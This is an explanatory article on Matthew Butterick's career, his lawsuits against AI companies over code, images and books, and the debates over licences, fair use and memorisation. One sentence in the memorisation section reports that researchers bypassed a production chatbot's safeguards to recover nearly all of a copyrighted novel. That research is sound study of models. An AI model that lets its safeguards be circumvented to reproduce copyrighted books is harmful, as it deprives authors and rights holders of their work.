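# Matthew Butterick's essays and interviews on generative AI and human creators

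## Who is Matthew Butterick, and what has he published on generative AI?

Matthew Butterick is an American typographer, programmer, writer and lawyer. In November 2022 he helped file what he and his colleagues believed was the first US class action over generative AI, software trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images or code. He now lists eight cases of his against AI companies, on behalf of programmers, artists and authors. He also argues his side on his blog, in press interviews and on websites about the lawsuits. The early pieces deal mostly with software licences and copyright. By June 2026, when he published the long essay *Extinction-level capitalism*, he was writing about unemployment, concentrated wealth and the survival of democracy.

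### From typefaces to lawsuits

Butterick grew up in New Hampshire and went to Harvard. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Billion-Dollar Copyright Battle Starts With a Font Designer* reports that he learned to print there with fifteenth-century technology at a small dormitory press while mastering digital typesetting on Macintosh computers. He graduated in 1992 and designed digital typefaces for a few years, then moved to San Francisco and founded Atomic Vision, a company that built websites for businesses and grew to more than 25 employees. In 1999 he sold it to Red Hat, whose business is based on open-source software, meaning code that anyone may reuse under stated terms.

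Butterick stayed on at Red Hat for two years. Microsoft was then campaigning against open source, arguing that programs built from other people's code would be full of intellectual-property violations. Its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called open source a "cancer". Two decades later, Butterick made much the same accusation against a Microsoft product.

After Red Hat, he went to law school at the University of California, Los Angeles. He set his first legal-writing assignment in Stempel Garamond, a typeface common in book publishing, and his professor told him to use Courier, a typewriter face, for the next one because the courts required it. Butterick looked up the rules of several courts and found that they didn't require Courier. He graduated in 2007, shortly before the recession made work scarce for junior lawyers, and started a website, *Typography for Lawyers*, on how to lay out legal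 documents. The site became a book, which became a standard reference. At least two appeals courts publish their opinions in Equity, a font he designed, and in 2024 another, the federal Seventh Circuit, told lawyers to "believe Butterick" on typography.

Butterick also met his legal partner, Joseph Saveri, through his fonts. Saveri, a class-action lawyer in San Francisco, had bought one and followed Butterick's blog. In June 2022 Butterick posted a warning there about GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft tool that suggests code as a programmer types, and Saveri emailed to ask whether he saw a viable case. By September Butterick had reactivated his law licence, after 12 years away from practice. Butterick (2022) announced an investigation of Copilot on 17 October and a lawsuit on 3 November. ChatGPT was released at the end of that month, so this first suit came before most of the public had used a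 chatbot like it.

### How training works, and the law around it

Training begins when a company copies text, often with a scraper (a program that downloads web pages in bulk), and runs it through the model in fragments. For each fragment, the model predicts which word is likely to come next. The training software compares that prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word slightly more probable. After an enormous number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any passage a user types. A lawyer writing on Mass Law Blog also describes prediction as the core of the technology. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Usually, the software adds random noise to a picture and trains the model to remove it. The finished system starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's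 words.

A trained model is a very large set of parameters and doesn't contain a folder of the original files. It can still sometimes reproduce parts of its training data closely or exactly, which is known as memorisation. A company might therefore infringe copyright at two points, when it copies works to train the model and when the model produces something too close to one of them. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, described the copying for training to Bloomberg Law as "the big kahuna".

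An open-source licence lets anyone copy, change and pass on a program, usually on condition that they credit the author and include the licence text. The MIT licence, which Butterick prefers for his own software, requires little more than that. The GNU General Public License, or GPL, is stricter: anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code must release the whole program under the GPL too. Licence terms can therefore conflict. In *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, Butterick explains that he cannot put GPL code in his own MIT-licensed projects, because he would be granting permissions he never had. His suit over Copilot names 11 popular licences, all of which require attribution.

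Fair use can override all of this. US law allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission, and judges decide case by case on four factors: the purpose of the use (including whether it is commercial and whether it transforms the original into something new), the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. AI companies' favourite precedent is Google Books. Google scanned millions of books and showed short snippets in search results. The Authors Guild sued in 2005, and an appeals court eventually held that the copying was fair because a searchable database was a "highly transformative" use. If training a model is also fair use, licence conditions don't apply to it, since nobody needs a licence for copying that the law already permits. Butterick conceded that point in his first post on Copilot, but added that a model's output might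 still infringe if its training did not.

A class action allows a few named people to sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. It is only a proposed class action until a judge certifies the class. After that, a judgment or settlement normally binds every member who has not opted out. Class actions matter to creators because each creator's loss may be small compared with the cost of a federal lawsuit. Butterick has a similar problem with his online font business. He wrote in *Will AI obliterate the rule of law?* that it runs on an honour system because chasing infringers would be "financially irrational", even for a lawyer like him. In the Copilot case, the proposed class may contain millions of GitHub users.

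### His cases and his interests

The list of cases on the website of Butterick's law practice begins with *Doe v. GitHub*, which is about code. The plaintiffs are anonymous because he and Saveri reported death threats after they announced their investigation. *Andersen v. Stability AI* is about image generators. Book authors are the plaintiffs in *In re OpenAI ChatGPT Litigation*, *Kadrey v. Meta*, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* and *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, which is against the software company Databricks. The other two cases on the list are *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* and *Hendrix v. Apple*.

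Butterick has a stake in these disputes as a programmer, a designer and a writer. He has worked with open-source software since 1998. *GitHub Copilot investigation* (2022) mentions his contributions to the programming language Racket, his publishing system Pollen, and AI software he wrote for his own use. He also sells fonts and publishes books on the web. He depends on people visiting his site to read the books, so a chatbot that supplied the same information would cost him money even if it never repeated his sentences. He says that AI companies copied his work into their training data without consent, credit or compensation. Speaking of his three careers, he told Bloomberg Law, "I felt like it was over if this AI thing wasn't addressed."

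His fourth interest is as plaintiffs' counsel. U.S. class-action lawyers usually take their fee from the class's recovery, with the judge's approval, so a large settlement would ordinarily pay Butterick as well as his clients. He also does research and consulting for other firms with AI cases. Some people who share his view of Copilot distrust the arrangement. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends open-source licensing, told Bloomberg Law that the Conservancy had discussed joining the Copilot suit as a plaintiff. He said the talks collapsed because the lawyers cared more about winning money for programmers than about changing the system. Butterick declined to answer that charge.

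He discloses most of this. A section near the top of the 2026 essay gives his role as co-counsel and points out that readers can license the fonts it uses. But how to read his claims still depends on the kind of text they appear in. A litigation website's description of Copilot as a product of "unprecedented open-source software piracy" is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, written to win public support. The blog posts are harder to classify. Two from 2023 carry notes that separate them from the litigation, yet one of them bases its main objection to generative AI on "massive violations of law", which is what he was asking the courts to find.

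### The essays, websites and interviews

Butterick blogged about fonts, functional programming and Kickstarter well before he took up AI. His archive page shows the order of his posts but not their dates, so some of the dates in the table below are inferences.

Butterick's later work on generative AI grew out of his June 2022 post about Copilot. In it he argued that the tool was an engine for breaking open-source licences, and he kept updating the post until February 2026. The litigation websites came next. Boing Boing's *Artists sue developers of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion claiming copyright infringement* (2023) reported the launch of the second, for the artists' case. A third covers the language-model suits, the first of which dates from 28 June 2023, according to Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *ChatGPT Language Model Litigation*. On that site Saveri and Butterick write for book authors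 in much the same terms they had used for programmers and artists.

Meanwhile, the blog had moved beyond copyright. In *Camera obscura*, Butterick argued that schools should probably forbid chatbots, because writing assignments exist to teach research and a chatbot supplies an answer without any. He compared a teacher who lets students draft with a chatbot to one who secretly replaces every student's essay with chatbot text, and asked why anyone should object less to the first. The comparison is weaker than he allows, since students in the first class can reject or rewrite what the chatbot gives them. Within a few months, he warned in the rule-of-law post that people would hand decisions to machines to escape legal responsibility for them.

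Butterick probably wrote *Chief Justice John Roberts on AI and the judiciary* in early 2024, since Roberts had made AI the theme of his annual report on the federal courts on 31 December 2023. In *AI scraping & “publicly available web data”*, Butterick then disputed the idea that anything accessible on the web is there with its author's permission. In *Domination*, he turned to catastrophic risk and suggested that a dangerous AI might be stupid and go unnoticed for a long time. The newest entry in the archive is *The end of the beginning*, which was online by January 2025.

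The earliest interview in the table, on copyright and AI, is with the Lawyerist Podcast (2023), a programme for practising lawyers. Bloomberg Law's profile is the fullest source on his life and includes his critics' views. Wired and the Spanish newspaper El País cast him as a campaigner. Wired's headline described him as the leader of "the Human Resistance Against AI", and El País quoted him calling the dispute "the fight of our lives". He was more measured with Bloomberg Law, saying that neither he nor his clients oppose AI as a technology.

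In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick moved almost entirely away from copyright and argued that AI would damage liberal democracy even if it worked exactly as its makers intend. The essay refers to events "as of June 2026", and a blogger had already recommended it on 15 June in *On Inherent AI Risk* (2026).

| Date | Work | Kind | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2022 | *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me* | Blog post | Day counts in its updates |
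| 17 October 2022 | *GitHub Copilot investigation* | Litigation website | Butterick's announcement of the suit |
| 3 November 2022 | GitHub Copilot litigation | Litigation website | Dated entry |
| 13 January 2023 | Stable Diffusion litigation | Litigation website | Boing Boing, four days later |
| January to April 2023 | *Camera obscura* | Blog post | Mention of two pending lawsuits; archive order |
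| 30 March 2023 | Lawyerist Podcast | Interview | Programme listing |
| About April 2023 | *Will AI obliterate the rule of law?* | Blog post | Links to that month's news |
| From mid-2023 | Language-model litigation | Litigation website | Filing of the OpenAI suit |
| About December 2023 | Bloomberg Law | Profile and interview | Court hearing "last month" |
| Exact date unknown | *Meet the Lawyer Leading the Human Resistance Against AI* (Wired) | Profile | None |
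| Exact date unknown | *The activist who's taking on artificial intelligence in the courts* (El País) | Interview | None |
| Probably early 2024 | *Chief Justice John Roberts on AI and the judiciary* | Blog post | Roberts's report; archive order |
| Probably 2024 | *AI scraping & “publicly available web data”* | Blog post | Archive order |
| Probably 2024 | *Domination* | Blog post | Archive order |
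| By 20 January 2025 | *The end of the beginning* | Blog post | Stored copy of the archive page |
| June 2026 | *Extinction-level capitalism* | Essay | Its own text; *On Inherent AI Risk* |

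## Why did he think Copilot threatened open-source software?

In June 2022 Butterick argued that Copilot broke open-source licences by reproducing code without the credit and terms they require, but he thought it would do open source no lasting harm. By October he was calling it a "parasite". He now also argued that programmers who get code from Copilot stop visiting the projects it came from, so those projects lose users, bug reports and contributors. The two claims are independent, since a version of Copilot that credited every author might still keep people away from their projects.

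### The licence problem

Butterick tested Copilot by typing the first line of a JavaScript function to find the nth prime number. Copilot filled in the rest, but its code relied on a second function, `isPrime`, which didn't exist. When he typed that name, Copilot wrote that function too. Its loop tried every smaller number as a divisor, although it could have stopped at the square root. Butterick compared using the tool to correcting a 12-year-old's homework over and over.

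He was more troubled by where the code came from. Microsoft said that Copilot's training data included "billions of lines of public code", and Copilot's suggestions came with no record of their origin. Microsoft advised users to take the same precautions as with any code they hadn't written, including "IP scanning", which Butterick took to mean checking for intellectual-property violations. He thought users couldn't do this, because Microsoft gave them none of the information they would need.

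The prime-number test doesn't show copying. Better evidence appeared in October, when Tim Davis, a professor at Texas A&M, published examples of Copilot reproducing large chunks of his code word for word. Butterick cited them on the investigation site. One of Davis's prompts asked for matrix code "in the style of Tim Davis". A prompt like that shows what Copilot can be made to produce, but is poor evidence of how often it copies in ordinary use.

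Suppose a programmer, Ana, publishes a matrix function under the MIT licence. Ben finds it in her repository (the project's online folder) and copies it into his company's product. He may change the function, sell the product and keep the rest of his code secret, but he must include Ana's copyright notice and the licence text with the copy, usually in a file that ships with the product. He has seen her project, so he knows where to report a bug.

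Carla needs the same function and is using Copilot as it worked in 2022. She types a comment describing the function into her editor, and Copilot suggests Ana's code line for line. Carla presses a key to accept it without seeing Ana's name, the repository or the licence. If copyright protects the passage, she has the same duty as Ben but no way of knowing it. Under the stricter GPL, her company might also have to release its whole program.

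Butterick proposed keeping licence information attached to code throughout the model. Copilot users could then check where each part of a suggestion came from, or ask for suggestions based only on MIT-licensed code. He compared this to the chain of custody that lawyers must show for evidence at trial. He expected people to object that AI models don't work this way, and answered that the limits of current systems might not last. But training spreads the influence of each file across the model's parameters, so a suggestion may have no single source. A simpler fix is to compare finished suggestions with the training data and tell the user about any match. TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright*, a post on a technology-law blog, supports a proposal of this kind. It would help users, but it would do little for authors whose code Copilot had blended with other people's.

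Some programmers wanted a new open-source licence that forbade AI training. Butterick opposed the idea because open-source licences had never restricted what people used the code for, and a ban would also shut out AI systems that treated authors better.

### Is the copying unlawful?

One objection is that most of Copilot's suggestions are too short or too routine for copyright to protect. As TechnoLlama points out, infringement requires substantial reproduction, and a small snippet copied into a larger program is unlikely to meet that standard. Copyright also protects the way a programmer expresses a method but not the method itself, and there is a limited number of sensible ways to test whether a number is prime.

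Butterick accepted part of this in June, when he wrote that finishing a single line probably produces "no license violations worth worrying about". But Microsoft was selling Copilot as a tool for writing whole blocks, and all 14 examples on its landing page showed it doing so. This addresses length, but a whole block can also be routine. His claim is strong for long, distinctive passages like Davis's but weak for the everyday code that programmers probably request most.

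The companies' broader defence was that training is lawful whatever the licences require. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said in 2021 that training on public data is fair use and that Copilot's output belongs to the user, "just like with a compiler", which translates a program into a form that a machine can run. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy asked Microsoft and GitHub that June for legal authority to support their position, and says they provided none. Butterick replied on the investigation site that no US court had directly decided the question. He acknowledged that judges might find some kinds of training fair and others not.

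His best reply is that Copilot's output raises a separate question, as he had noted in June. A compiler changes the form of the programmer's own code, whereas Copilot can add someone else's code. Even if OpenAI was entitled to copy Ana's function for training, that doesn't mean Carla may put it in a product without including Ana's notice.

He wrongly expected the risk to make careful organisations ban Copilot and similar tools, so he wasn't worried about open source. By October 2024, AI was generating more than a quarter of new code at Google, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economics paper. In February 2026 Butterick added a note to his post admitting that the bans hadn't come. He still considered the legal question open, and quoted the programming-language engineer Chris Lattner on an AI-written compiler. Lattner said the code of two existing compilers was clearly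 in the training data and that the AI had "effectively translated large swaths" of it.

### From licences to communities

Butterick explained on the investigation site why he had changed his mind. He still wasn't worried about the short term. But looking back on nearly 25 years in open source, he decided he had been treating it as a fixed group of people, when it depends on a steady supply of newcomers.

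Butterick called Copilot a "walled garden", a closed service that keeps its users inside. He argued that programmers who get code from Copilot never have to learn who wrote it, so they have no reason to visit the project's issue tracker (its public list of bugs and requests), join its mailing list or offer improvements. Authors then lose much of their reason for sharing code. Butterick wrote that he and other open-source developers "don't do it for the money"; their reward is a community that tests and improves their work. He predicted that as projects declined, Copilot would have worse code to learn from and would itself get worse.

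Authors couldn't keep their code from being used to train Copilot by leaving GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. Butterick had moved his own projects off it that summer, but he pointed out that the fair-use argument would cover public code anywhere on the internet. He suggested that Microsoft could have made participation voluntary or paid programmers to contribute training data.

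David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, found the forecast baffling. In *The scarcity scarecrows of open source*, he asked how autocompleting a function could destroy communities that maintain software together. He thought half the benefit of using open source came from a long-run relationship with other practitioners, which a one-off piece of code doesn't replace. He added that programmers already install bundled packages without visiting a project's home page. In a blog post responding to the investigation site, Weinberg (2022) doubted that casual users contribute much to a community. Maintainers, the people who run a project and review changes to it, may already have more fleeting contacts than they want.

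Hansson's objection was a good one against the Copilot of 2022, which mostly wrote functions. It is weaker now that a coding agent can write a substitute for a small library, or choose and install one without the programmer reading its documentation. Some people who would once have learned how a project works by using it directly may never come across it.

### Have projects lost people or income?

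When *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* appeared in January 2026, Butterick added it to his June post as support. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. The paper argues that this can reduce the income of people who maintain open-source software. A maintainer might give a library away and earn a living by selling support or a paid version to people who read the documentation. If AI agents use the library on those people's behalf, the maintainer loses customers even though just as many people use the library. The paper accepts that AI makes programmers more productive, but concludes that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption" if developers' revenue depends entirely on direct contact with users.

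Because of that condition, the conclusion doesn't apply directly to projects that rely on grants or on the paid time of companies' employees. It also comes from an economic model, supported by descriptive data on how AI use has spread, and not from measurements of income that maintainers have lost. The paper offers a plausible way for AI to harm some projects, but it doesn't confirm Butterick's prediction, which was a loss of people in communities where he said no money changed hands.

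The evidence on participation is mostly more encouraging. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) combined 13,360 AI conversation sessions from 1,356 open-source repositories with the repositories' histories and a survey of developers. After adopting AI, projects generally gained contributors and depended less on a few people for their code. Code quality and the share of proposed changes accepted held steady. Developers said AI made it easier to contribute, though they worried about the burden of reviewing other people's AI-generated code.

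These results are evidence against a general collapse, but the study looked at projects whose developers use AI, and these tended to be small, less mature and less collaborative. Butterick worried about the projects whose code AI tools use and whose users they might draw away. A well-known library could lose visitors while thousands of small projects gained contributors. A gain after adoption also doesn't prove that AI caused it, since young projects often grow anyway.

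Broader counts have a similar limitation. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites research by Daniotti and colleagues, who analysed the work of 170,000 developers on GitHub and found that adopting AI was associated with a 3.6% rise in quarterly code contributions. GitHub says it has over 150 million developers and 518 million projects. The amount of code and the number of projects could grow even as fewer people report bugs to the projects that everyone else relies on. To test Butterick's forecast properly, researchers would need to follow established projects over several years and compare those whose users switched to AI with similar projects whose users didn't.

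His prediction that the tools would deteriorate has held up worst. AI coding has improved rapidly since 2022, so if open-source communities are shrinking, the effect hasn't yet shown up in the quality of AI-written code.

### The lawsuit and the money

Butterick concluded on the investigation site that someone had to test Copilot's legality before the damage became irreparable. He and his colleagues sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, and filed another suit for two more programmers a week later. Butterick listed breaches of the open-source licences and of GitHub's terms and privacy policy among the claims. The first suit also relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing copyright-management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. It didn't include an ordinary claim of copyright infringement.

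The Software Freedom Conservancy shared Butterick's anger at Copilot but distrusted the lawsuit as a remedy. Its main concern was copyleft, the principle behind the GPL's release rule. In *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022), published the day after the filing, the group asked the plaintiffs to endorse its principle that enforcement "must never prioritize financial gain". It warned that even a victory might harm free software if the remedy left GitHub's conduct unchanged. Kuhn drew on the same principle when he complained to Bloomberg Law about the lawyers' interest in money, a complaint Butterick declined to address. Kuhn said the goal of open-source licensing is to keep software freely available to everyone.

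Kuhn's complaint has some merit. Neither voluntary participation nor payment, two of the alternatives Butterick proposed, would oblige Copilot's users to share the programs they built. But the proposed class includes people who chose the MIT licence and never asked for copyleft, so a remedy designed around the GPL wouldn't suit all of them. In *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, Corbet (2022) also doubted that the suit would lead to good results for free software.

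The case has since narrowed. The trial judge, Jon Tigar, first dismissed several claims, including fraud and negligence, but let the licence claim and part of the DMCA claim proceed. In 2024 he dismissed the rest of the DMCA claim. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), he reasoned that the law covered only identical copies and that the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged that Copilot produced any. That September he let them appeal that ruling before the rest of the case was over, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

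The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them on 16 September 2026. Writing for the panel in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. But section 1202 forbids removing or altering information, and on the programmers' own account Copilot creates new works that never contained any. In Carla's case, Copilot would have generated new text without a notice, even if the text matched Ana's, rather than removing the notice from a copy of Ana's file. The panel refused to consider a separate "input" theory of liability because the programmers had forfeited it.

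Technology companies and some digital-rights advocates welcomed the decision. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) called it a "big win" for internet users and programmers, the people Butterick says he is defending, in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. CCIA, an industry group that had filed a brief in the case, said in the full title of *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the court "saves AI Training". That overstates the ruling, which decided only the claim about Copilot's output and did not rely on fair use. CCIA itself acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to liability, and that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

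Two claims for breach of contract weren't part of the appeal and are still before Tigar's court. Of the claims left, these are closest to Butterick's original complaint about licences. Four years after he filed the suit, it is still a proposed class action, and no court has ruled on whether Copilot breaches an open-source licence.

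## What does he say generative AI takes from artists and writers?

When Butterick took up the cause of artists and writers in January 2023, he argued that AI companies copied their work without consent, credit or compensation and then sold products whose output competes with it. He said that creators would lose their living and that the companies would eventually run short of new human work to train on. This argument didn't depend on licences, because most illustrators and novelists had not offered their work to AI companies on any terms, whereas open-source programmers had offered their code to the public on conditions.

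### From copying to lost income

The companies hardly dispute that they copied. In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*, Butterick (2023) said the generator was trained on five billion images. They came from a public list of web addresses compiled by LAION, a German organisation, so artists could search for their own work. Kelly McKernan, a watercolour painter in Nashville and one of the three plaintiffs, found their portfolio using a site called Have I Been Trained? In *We've filed lawsuits challenging ChatGPT, LLaMA, and other language models*, about the later suits over text, Saveri and Butterick alleged that many of the books probably came from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated copies. They called generative AI "human intelligence, repackaged and divorced from its creators".

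Butterick priced the images at a nominal dollar each and compared the resulting $5 billion with the 1990 theft from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, whose missing art is worth about $500 million. The comparison is poor because the artists, unlike the museum, still have their work. They may lose customers, so his argument depends heavily on the claim about competition.

Butterick wrote that Stable Diffusion could "flood the market" with images and do permanent damage to artists. He cited DeviantArt, a long-established site where artists share their work, which had released a paid app that runs on Stable Diffusion. He said AI pictures then inundated the site and crowded out the people who had built it. McKernan told Bloomberg Law that AI art was already competing with theirs and that they might quit if the lawsuit failed. When the lawyers sued Meta over books, Joseph Saveri Law Firm predicted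 in its announcement that such products would "eliminate 'author' as a viable career path". These are forecasts and individual experiences. Butterick gave no figures for lost income, and that omission later hurt his side in court.

He described the final step to Bloomberg Law as the collapse of a triangle of creators, AI companies and customers, in which unpaid artists stop working, AI models have less to train on, and the product gets worse. He had made the same forecast about Copilot, but Copilot has kept improving, and so have image and text models. His case doesn't depend on this step, because an illustrator who loses her living has a grievance even if the next model is excellent.

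### Learning, plagiarism and the public web

AI companies often compare training to human learning. Butterick objected that people don't need to copy millions of books to learn. He also accused the companies of dropping the comparison when it became awkward, and calling a model a "black box" when it does "something nasty". In his web-scraping post, Butterick accepted that nobody had settled whether language models learn or plagiarise. For those who believe they learn, he pointed to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

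He then argued that the distinction does not address his own problem, the loss of visitors to his websites. A lawyer who wants advice on line spacing might find Butterick's page, read it and perhaps license a font. If a chatbot that learned from the page gives her the same advice in different words, no one has plagiarised, but he has lost a possible customer. He wrote that he would call a human who deliberately made such a substitute a "ripoff", and that this was true "financially, morally, legally".

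The word "legally" goes too far. As with code, copyright protects his wording but not his advice, so a rival may study his book and write a competing guide. The chatbot differs because a company copied the whole work to make it, and because one product can compete with thousands of writers at once. The main issue in *Kadrey v. Meta* became whether those differences matter in law.

Butterick also attacked the phrase "publicly available web data". He wrote that it suggests authors put the material online, when AI companies use it for anything a scraper can reach. He found several copies of his own book through Anna's Archive, a site that links to pirated works. Companies tell authors who object to use robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the scrapers its owner wants to keep out. Scrapers may ignore it. Each company's scraper also has a different name, so owners must keep adding to the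 list, and a writer's robots.txt doesn't protect copies on other people's sites. Butterick doubted that the courts would help, because he expected a company to argue that federal copyright law overrides a contract claim. That would leave a copyright suit, which few web writers could afford.

### Luddites and licences

Butterick said that his core objection was to lawbreaking. He expressly excluded job losses, which come with every wave of technology, and competition, which artists are used to. In April 2023 he answered critics who called objectors like him Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He replied that most working artists depend on digital tools and adopt anything that keeps them profitable. He used four programming languages to run his font business and had written his own font editor. He thought many artists would love AI tools of "the ethical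 and legal kind".

That fits awkwardly with what he had written three months earlier about a flooded market. The two views could both hold if competition is unfair only when unlawful copying makes it possible. But under fair use, whether the copying is lawful depends partly on how much the result competes with the original. If courts decide that training is lawful, his April objection will no longer apply, even though artists will still have lost sales.

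Butterick proposed licensing as the remedy. On the Lawyerist Podcast, he compared the AI companies with Napster, the service that let people share music files without paying. Some people said streaming was here to stay and others said Napster was infringing copyright, and he thought both were right. Lawsuits destroyed Napster, and then Apple and Spotify made deals with rights holders. He also pointed to the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which he believed had just announced an image generator trained only on pictures it had the rights to. The host, Zack Glaser, replied that musicians in his home city of Nashville still don't earn enough from the streaming deals. Butterick conceded that the terms might be unfair but said the services were at least legal. He suspected that AI companies preferred fair use because they wanted to use everything for free, forever.

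Meta's conduct lends some support to that suspicion. According to midpage's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the company first tried to license books for training, gave up after logistical problems, and downloaded them from shadow libraries. Those problems also complicate Butterick's position, since a model may need work from millions of owners.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) object in *EFF to Courts* that using copyright to protect established gatekeepers helps neither the public nor individual artists. A publisher or photo agency may well collect the fee and pass on little of it, which was Glaser's worry about music. Butterick's principle of consent doesn't specify how to divide the money.

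Butterick doesn't seem to want generative AI abolished. He told Lawyerist that people who want image generators should have them. Wired's 2023 label, "the Human Resistance Against AI", which he displays on his law practice's website, is good publicity but overstates his demands.

### Is an image generator a collage tool?

Butterick called Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". On the lawsuit website he described diffusion as a way of storing pictures. He said the software adds noise to an image in steps, records each change, and can then reverse the steps to recover a slightly degraded copy. On this account, a model resembles an MP3 or JPEG file, and every new picture is a blend of stored ones.

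Training works differently. The software takes a picture, x₀, and some random noise, ε, and mixes them:

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

Here a runs from 1, for a clean picture, to 0, for pure noise. The model receives the mixture x, the noise level and the picture's caption, and predicts ε. The software adjusts the model to reduce the error, then moves on to another picture without storing the steps for each image. The finished model makes a new picture by applying the same kind of prediction to random noise. Butterick was right that Stable Diffusion works on compressed versions of pictures, known as latent images, but the finished model does not contain a library of them to cut up. In TechnoLlama's *Artists file class action lawsuit against Stability AI*, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz said the collage argument was flawed because it misrepresented the technology.

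The size of the model file is also evidence against this claim. The original Stable Diffusion file was about four gigabytes, or four billion bytes, which is less than one byte for each of the five billion pictures. Even if the developers had trained on only a tenth of those pictures, the file would have had room for about eight bytes per picture, while a small JPEG needs tens of thousands.

But some images can take up far more of a model's capacity than the average, because they appear many times in its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. Among the 175 million results, they identified near-copies of only about 100 training images. They had chosen the images most likely to be copied, so copying is probably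 much rarer in ordinary use. Butterick's JPEG comparison is still reasonable for those 100 or so images.

Text models have memorised much more of some works than of others. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models short passages from books and calculated how likely they were to continue the text word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, meaning it would reproduce the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, by Butterick's client Richard Kadrey, the figure was about 0.1%. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered nearly all of the same Harry Potter book. From GPT-4.1 they recovered about 4%.

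Memorisation varies enormously between books and between models. "Collage tool" is wrong as a general description of these systems, but it is also wrong to claim that they contain no copies. Famous and frequently duplicated works are the most likely to be memorised, which doesn't help the typical author or illustrator in a class action.

Butterick went further, arguing that every generated image is "necessarily" derived from the training images, whatever it looks like. Judges resisted this argument. In November 2023 Saveri told Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in the authors' case against Meta, that Llama and all its answers infringed the comedian Sarah Silverman's book. "My head explodes trying to understand that," Chhabria said, and he soon dismissed the theory. William Orrick, the judge in the artists' case, also told the lawyers to improve their complaint. They added examples of AI images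 resembling their clients' work, and in August 2024 he let the main copyright claims proceed, leaving the question of whether Stable Diffusion contains protected works to be decided on the evidence.

### Search engines and substitutes

When people cited the Google Books ruling to dispute his view, Butterick answered that a search index sends its users to the original. Google's image search shows thumbnails that link to the pages they came from, while an image generator supplies a finished picture without directing users to any original. He told Lawyerist that fair use has a fairly consistent "red line", which defendants cross when they use a work to make a substitute for it.

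Pamela Samuelson, the Berkeley copyright scholar, doubted Butterick's forecast. She told Bloomberg Law that streaming had opened up the music industry, that artists already use AI to improve their work, and that perhaps "some of this 'doom, doom, doom'" won't happen. Her caution is fair, but it leaves open who should bear the loss if Butterick is right. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who was then defending Meta and Stability AI, said he expected the companies to win on whether training needs permission. In October 2026, he said in the University of Auckland's *Generative AI tests limits of copyright* (2026) that the law's response could have major consequences for the technology's future.

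Mike Masnick, who founded the Copia Institute, a technology-policy think tank, makes a broader objection. In September 2026 he wrote in support of a US Justice Department brief in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, saying that training "absolutely is fair use". He argued that a contrary ruling would endanger search engines, book scanning, reverse engineering and text mining for research, all of which involve copying whole works without permission.

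This is a serious problem for the slogan about consent, which would cover all those uses, but less of a problem for Butterick's point about substitutes. A court could protect a researcher who counts words in a million novels and still rule against a company that uses the novels to sell machine-written fiction. But this rule would require proof that readers or customers switch to the substitutes.

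### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including Kadrey and Silverman, asked Chhabria to rule that Meta's use of their books couldn't be fair. On 25 June 2025 he ruled for Meta. He found in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) that training Llama was a "highly transformative" use. The authors therefore "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor", market harm (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*).

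Their lawyers alleged two kinds of harm: Llama could reproduce snippets of the books, and Meta's copying had cost the authors licence fees for training. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. Llama wouldn't produce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even when experts tried to make it. The argument about fees was circular, because the authors could claim a lost fee only if Meta had needed permission.

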